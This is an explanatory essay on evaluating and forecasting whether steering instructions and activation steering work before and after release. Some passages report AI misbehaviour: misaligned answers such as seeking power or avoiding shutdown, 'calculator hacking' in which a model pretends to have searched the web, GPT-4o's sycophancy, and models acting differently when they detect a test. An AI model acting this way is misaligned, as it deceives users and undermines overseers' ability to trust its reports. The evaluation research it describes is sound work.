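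A low perplexity does not show that steering worked. When Vogels and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B on a hallucination task, a fixed strength of 1 gave the lowest perplexity of the four methods but reduced the number of successes by 22%. Repetition loops also lower perplexity, and they can pass a simple check for the trait. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a study of conflicts between system instructions and user requests, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report a steering setting at which 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops, but an automatic checker still counted 28% of all answers as following the system instruction. An unusually low perplexity is therefore worth flagging too.

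Perplexity misses fluent overgeneralization completely. An answer that has the requested emojis but has also become breezy and childish is ordinary, predictable text.

A developer can detect under-steering before reading any answers by estimating the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models. The estimate is the log-probability of each steered answer with the steering vector minus its log-probability without it, averaged over answers. If 1% of unsteered answers contain emojis, making every answer contain them requires a divergence of at least ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. If the measured divergence over whole answers is only 1 nat, at most about 36% of steered answers can contain emojis.

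A divergence well above the minimum is harder to interpret. If it is 9 nats, steering has changed the answers by 4.4 nats more than the emojis required. The extra could come from collapse, an unrequested trait or a harmless preference for one emoji. Divergence also doesn't detect overgeneralization that comes from associations the model has already learned, which are the usual source of stereotyped personas. For example, if nearly all of the unsteered model's emoji answers are breezy, the steered answers can become breezy while the divergence stays at the minimum.

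Measuring how far a steered model diverges from the unsteered one on unrelated prompts can catch steering that spreads beyond its intended cases. Billa used 50 such prompts, where the ideal divergence is zero, and found that steering had fewer side effects for the same benefit when the concept's linear accessibility was high. But the measure doesn't distinguish harmless rewording from harmful changes, and it covers only the prompts in the test set.

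### Signals for steering by prompt

Most of SteerBoost's measurements have no direct equivalent for prompting, because a prompt has no steering vector. A developer could run the first few tokens with and without the instruction and compare the activations, but Fan and colleagues tested only steering vectors.

Other researchers have looked for signals in the activations before the answer begins. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested three signals on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 600 prompts that each model had followed and 600 that it had not. The paper measured each signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

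| AUROC | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Prompts in familiar wording were no more likely to succeed than prompts in unfamiliar wording. A classifier that read the activations at the prompt's last token did clearly better than chance, but it would still be wrong too often to rely on.

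Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted a narrower outcome much more accurately. They gave models a system instruction and a user request that contradicted each other, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose, and used a classifier to predict which one the model would follow. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes, was 0.93 to 0.97 in three models with up to 20 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts, the type of conflict and the wording style alone were enough to reach 0.80. The tests covered format, wording and style, so the signal may not carry over to conflicts about meaning or safety.

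A signal that predicts a failure doesn't necessarily provide a way to fix it. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system instruction only from 13% to 16%. Averaging four separate directions, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 53%.

Success may be harder to predict from a reasoning model's activations before generation, because much can change between the prompt and the final answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that classifiers reading these activations predicted success rates less accurately when the model used a high level of reasoning.

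An answer can also start well and change partway through. In October 2026, news outlets including Российская газета (*Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы*, 2026) reported a formula for predicting when a chatbot switches from good answers to bad ones. The newspaper's figures match those in a preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026). The formula compares the average activation of the conversation so far, C, with the averages for sample phrases of desirable content, B, and undesirable content, D. If C · (D − B) is positive, it predicts an immediate switch. In tests of three prompts on seven older models, it correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases.

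The same calculation could predict when an answer will revert to the default style, by using the requested and default styles in place of good and bad content, but Johnson and Huo didn't test this. Their method also has trouble with negation, because a phrase and its negation share most of their words and so have similar activations.

### Counterparts in image generators

MAMBO-G, feedback guidance, and Collins and colleagues' limit on the length of the latent already compute similar signals while a picture forms and use them to adjust the guidance, much as In-Distribution Steering adjusts α. Their evaluations mainly measured the quality of the finished pictures, which doesn't show how reliably the signals would predict that a picture will fail.

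Guidance updates may be a poor predictor of failure, because Kang and Zwicker found that they looked almost the same in successful and failed videos. A more direct check would use the model's estimate of the clean picture. The layout forms early, so a developer could stop after a fifth of the steps, decode the estimate and see whether a requested object, such as a dog, is there. The estimate would still be blurry, so this check might catch missing objects but not wrong details.

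### Transfer to larger models

The evidence for predicting the outcome of activation steering comes from small models. ASTEER covers models of up to 3 billion parameters, Billa's tests up to 8 billion, and Vogels and colleagues' up to 9 billion. Two results suggest that prediction may also work on larger models. In the Pythia family, the correlation between linear accessibility and steering success rose from 0.42 at 160 million parameters to 0.86 at 6.9 billion. Accessibility in a 1.5-billion-parameter model also predicted which concepts would be steerable in an 8-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.85. But both results concern single tokens, and neither shows that a predictor of full answers will work on a model a hundred times larger.

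SteerBoost would probably need new training data for each model, because the useful range of α can differ by a factor of more than 20 between models. Producing the answers for one model and one kind of vector took about a day and a half on 15 graphics cards, even at this small size. The labels would also need a fourth category for answers that have the requested trait along with unrequested ones, which SteerBoost currently learns to classify as successes.

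Most of these signals also require access to the model's activations. People who use a commercial model only through its maker's interface usually don't have that access, so they have to test a steering instruction by collecting and reading the model's answers.

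## Testing a steering instruction before release

A developer who has read fifty good answers knows that an instruction works on those fifty requests. After release, it will apply to everything users type, so the developer needs to estimate the failure rate over all requests:

R = Σₓ D(x) × f(x),

where D(x) is the share of requests that have the form x, and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on such a request. A low R can hide a serious problem. If 1% of users write in Welsh and the instruction fails half the time for them, R rises by only 0.5 percentage points. A random sample of fifty requests also has a 61% chance of containing no Welsh at all.

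### Four kinds of test

Suppose again that a general assistant has the instruction "If the user describes symptoms, recommend seeing a doctor." Four kinds of test detect different failures:

| Test | Sample request | Correct answer | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction applies | "I've had a headache for four days and light hurts my eyes." | Helpful information and a recommendation to see a doctor | Under-steering |
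| The instruction doesn't apply | "The detective in my novel has a cough. What would he take for it in 1890?" | Remedies of the period, with no medical advice for the user | Overgeneralization |
| Unusual combination | "I'm a heart surgeon and my chest has hurt since lunch. Answer in a limerick." | A limerick that sends the surgeon to a doctor | A habit or stereotype that overrides the instruction |
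| Sweep of wording | The same requests, with "you might suggest", "recommend" and "always insist on" in the instruction | The same as above | Over-steering, and wording that works only by luck |

Requests where the instruction doesn't apply are most useful as tests when they are close to the boundary. If the instruction is about recommending a doctor, asking for the capital of France is too easy, because almost any model will answer without recommending one. Harder cases include a nursing student who asks for the symptoms of measles and a user whose cat is limping. The instruction is unclear in the second case because its author never said whether animals count.

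Testing every combination of six kinds of user, five answer formats and eight symptoms would take 240 requests, but 48 well-chosen requests can include every pair of features from different categories at least once. These would catch a model that omits the recommendation whenever a doctor asks for a limerick, but they could miss one that omits it only when a doctor asks for a limerick about a particular symptom.

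The sweep should repeat all the other tests at each wording, because stronger wording often reduces one kind of failure but increases another. For instance, "you might suggest" might fail on 20% of requests that describe symptoms and 1% of requests that only resemble them, while "always insist on" fails on 1% and 15%. If each kind of request makes up 5% of traffic, the stronger wording has the lower overall failure rate, 0.8% against 1.05%. If the requests that only resemble symptom descriptions make up 20% of traffic and the real ones stay at 5%, the weaker wording has the lower rate, 1.2% against 3.05%. These totals treat both failures as equally bad, which is doubtful when a missed recommendation could delay treatment. For activation steering or guidance, the developer would sweep α or γ instead of the wording.

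### How much a clean test rules out

Targeted tests are good at finding failures, but they don't show how common the failures are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about searches for extreme failures. To estimate the rate, the developer needs a random sample of realistic requests.

Suppose 3,000 such requests produce no failures. If the true failure rate is R, the chance of this result is (1 − R)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when R is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%, which allows 10,000 failures in ten million requests. With n requests and no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes three million requests without a failure.

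The bound also assumes the trials are independent. Running 30 requests 100 times each gives 3,000 answers but only 30 requests, so the share of requests that reliably fail could still be almost 10%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound for 3,000 clean trials doubles to 0.2%.

Direct sampling soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), reliably estimating a probability of about one in 100,000 may take a million samples. The paper proposes checking partly written answers and devoting more of the sampling to those that seem to be heading towards the failure.

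*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses activation steering to make failures more common. The method steers the model towards unsafe answers, samples from the steered version, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. If 10% of steered answers are failures and each is 10,000 times less probable under the original model, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. A thousand samples from the steered model would contain about a hundred failures, where a thousand from the original would probably contain none. But the estimate will be too low if the steered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model is prone to.

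### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Even a request that gets a good answer has some probability of producing a bad one, which they call its elicitation probability, p. Their method extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test:

1. Estimate p for each test request, either from token probabilities or by generating many answers.
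2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one request in n exceeds, where n is the expected number of requests after release, and convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose one request in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.03% of producing the failure, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1.8%. Then −ln p is about 8 and 4, respectively. If the trend stays straight on a log-log plot, −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in requests, reaching 2 at one in 10,000 and 1 at one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore produce the failure about 37% of the time, even if no test request did so more than a few percent of the time.

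Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the value for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

Another of their experiments is closer to testing a system instruction. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed misaligned behavior, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had raised that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Forecasts of how many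 system prompts would make the model give a misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of about 11. A simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

The forecast assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests. The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test.

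Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a forecast made by extending a straight line from test data can go wrong if the trend doesn't stay straight far beyond that data, or if the test omits the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. If one request in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million requests will probably contain none, while ten billion requests after release will contain about a hundred.

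They took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues probably saw fewer underestimates because a model wrote all their requests from similar instructions, so their test sets were less likely to lack a rare kind of request.

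Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. A developer who can only change the instruction can't train the model this way, but could make a separate forecast for each known kind of request.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product can take test requests from that product's traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool.

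OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Its method, replaying conversations, predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before, cover only some of these kinds of misbehaviour. On those, replaying conversations was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

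For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, mostly because many rates hardly changed. It also predicted only 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product. With a perfectly matched setup, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

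The same approach should work for a system instruction, though Williams and colleagues tested new models rather than new instructions. The developer would keep the model fixed and replay the same conversations with the old and new instructions. The assistant's earlier replies in each conversation follow the old instruction, so the model may well continue in the old style. The test could then understate how much the new instruction changes long conversations.

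Real conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do, which matters if a model follows an instruction more closely when it detects a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all of the traditional evaluations.

Developers without their own traffic can use public conversations, though the results are somewhat less accurate. Using WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even with OpenAI's own data, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit could still occur almost 50 times in ten million requests.

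### What standard benchmarks miss

Standard benchmarks can miss even serious damage. When Izawa and colleagues increased the strength of activation steering, the models' writing deteriorated badly before their scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, dropped much. IFEval mostly checks rules that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, and a rambling answer can satisfy those.

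A benchmark can also miss damage because it covers the wrong tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

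The instruction was meant to make the model less wordy, and the damage had little to do with that purpose. Anthropic had already noticed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems, so hard problems were natural to test. The test also has to be large. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a standard calculation gives about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, though using the same tasks for both versions can reduce that number.

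Average scores also hide inconsistency. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in families of four similar prompts. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

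If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so compounding could explain most of this drop. The prompts are also harder for models than typical easy requests, because each family started from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so the overall score is a poor estimate of how often a model breaks a written instruction. One text category tests instruction-following directly, with rules that require the model to suppress its natural output.

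A system instruction applies to every reply, so the chance of a failure compounds over a conversation. If each reply independently has a 97% chance of following the instruction, the chance that ten replies all follow it is 74%.

Repeating each test prompt also shows whether failures are concentrated in certain prompts or scattered across all of them. An average pass rate of 97% could mean that 3% of prompts always fail, or that every prompt fails 3% of the time. A prompt that fails every time often points to a gap in the instruction that rewriting could fix. If the failures are scattered, it may work better to check each answer and regenerate any that fail. Repeating every prompt many times takes a lot of compute, so *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few tries, and similarities between prompts, to choose which ones to repeat.

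### Staged release and monitoring

Some failures appear only after release because nobody thought to test for them. In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new instruction first. If a product handles ten million requests a day, giving the instruction to 1% of users applies it to about 100,000 requests a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests would happen about ten times on the first day. But if only one affected user in a hundred reports it, there is a 90% chance that the developer receives no report that day, so the developer also needs to check the answers automatically.

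The developer should choose the users who receive the instruction at random and compare them with everyone else over the same days. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because of changes to system prompts. Comparing the week after the instruction is introduced with the week before could therefore be misleading.

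Even a randomised comparison detects only what the developer measures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Users may well enjoy flattery, so whether they liked the model was a poor test for it. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust these results over the testers' judgement.

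To find unexpected side effects, a developer could compare the length, refusal rate and word frequencies of answers under the old and new instructions, then have someone read the answers that differ most. Comparing word frequencies would have shown ChatGPT's frequent use of "goblin" early, since OpenAI later found that use of the word had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found the link to the Nerdy personality only when it looked at which users' conversations contained the word, so it also helps to break the results down by setting and type of user.

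Overlapping changes make a problem much harder to trace. Anthropic's length limit was one of three changes that hurt Claude Code within a few weeks. They affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and at first the company couldn't reproduce the problems. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also plans a trial period and gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable. A developer with fewer resources can still release one change at a time and record which version of the instruction produced each answer, to find the cause of a problem and restore the previous version quickly.
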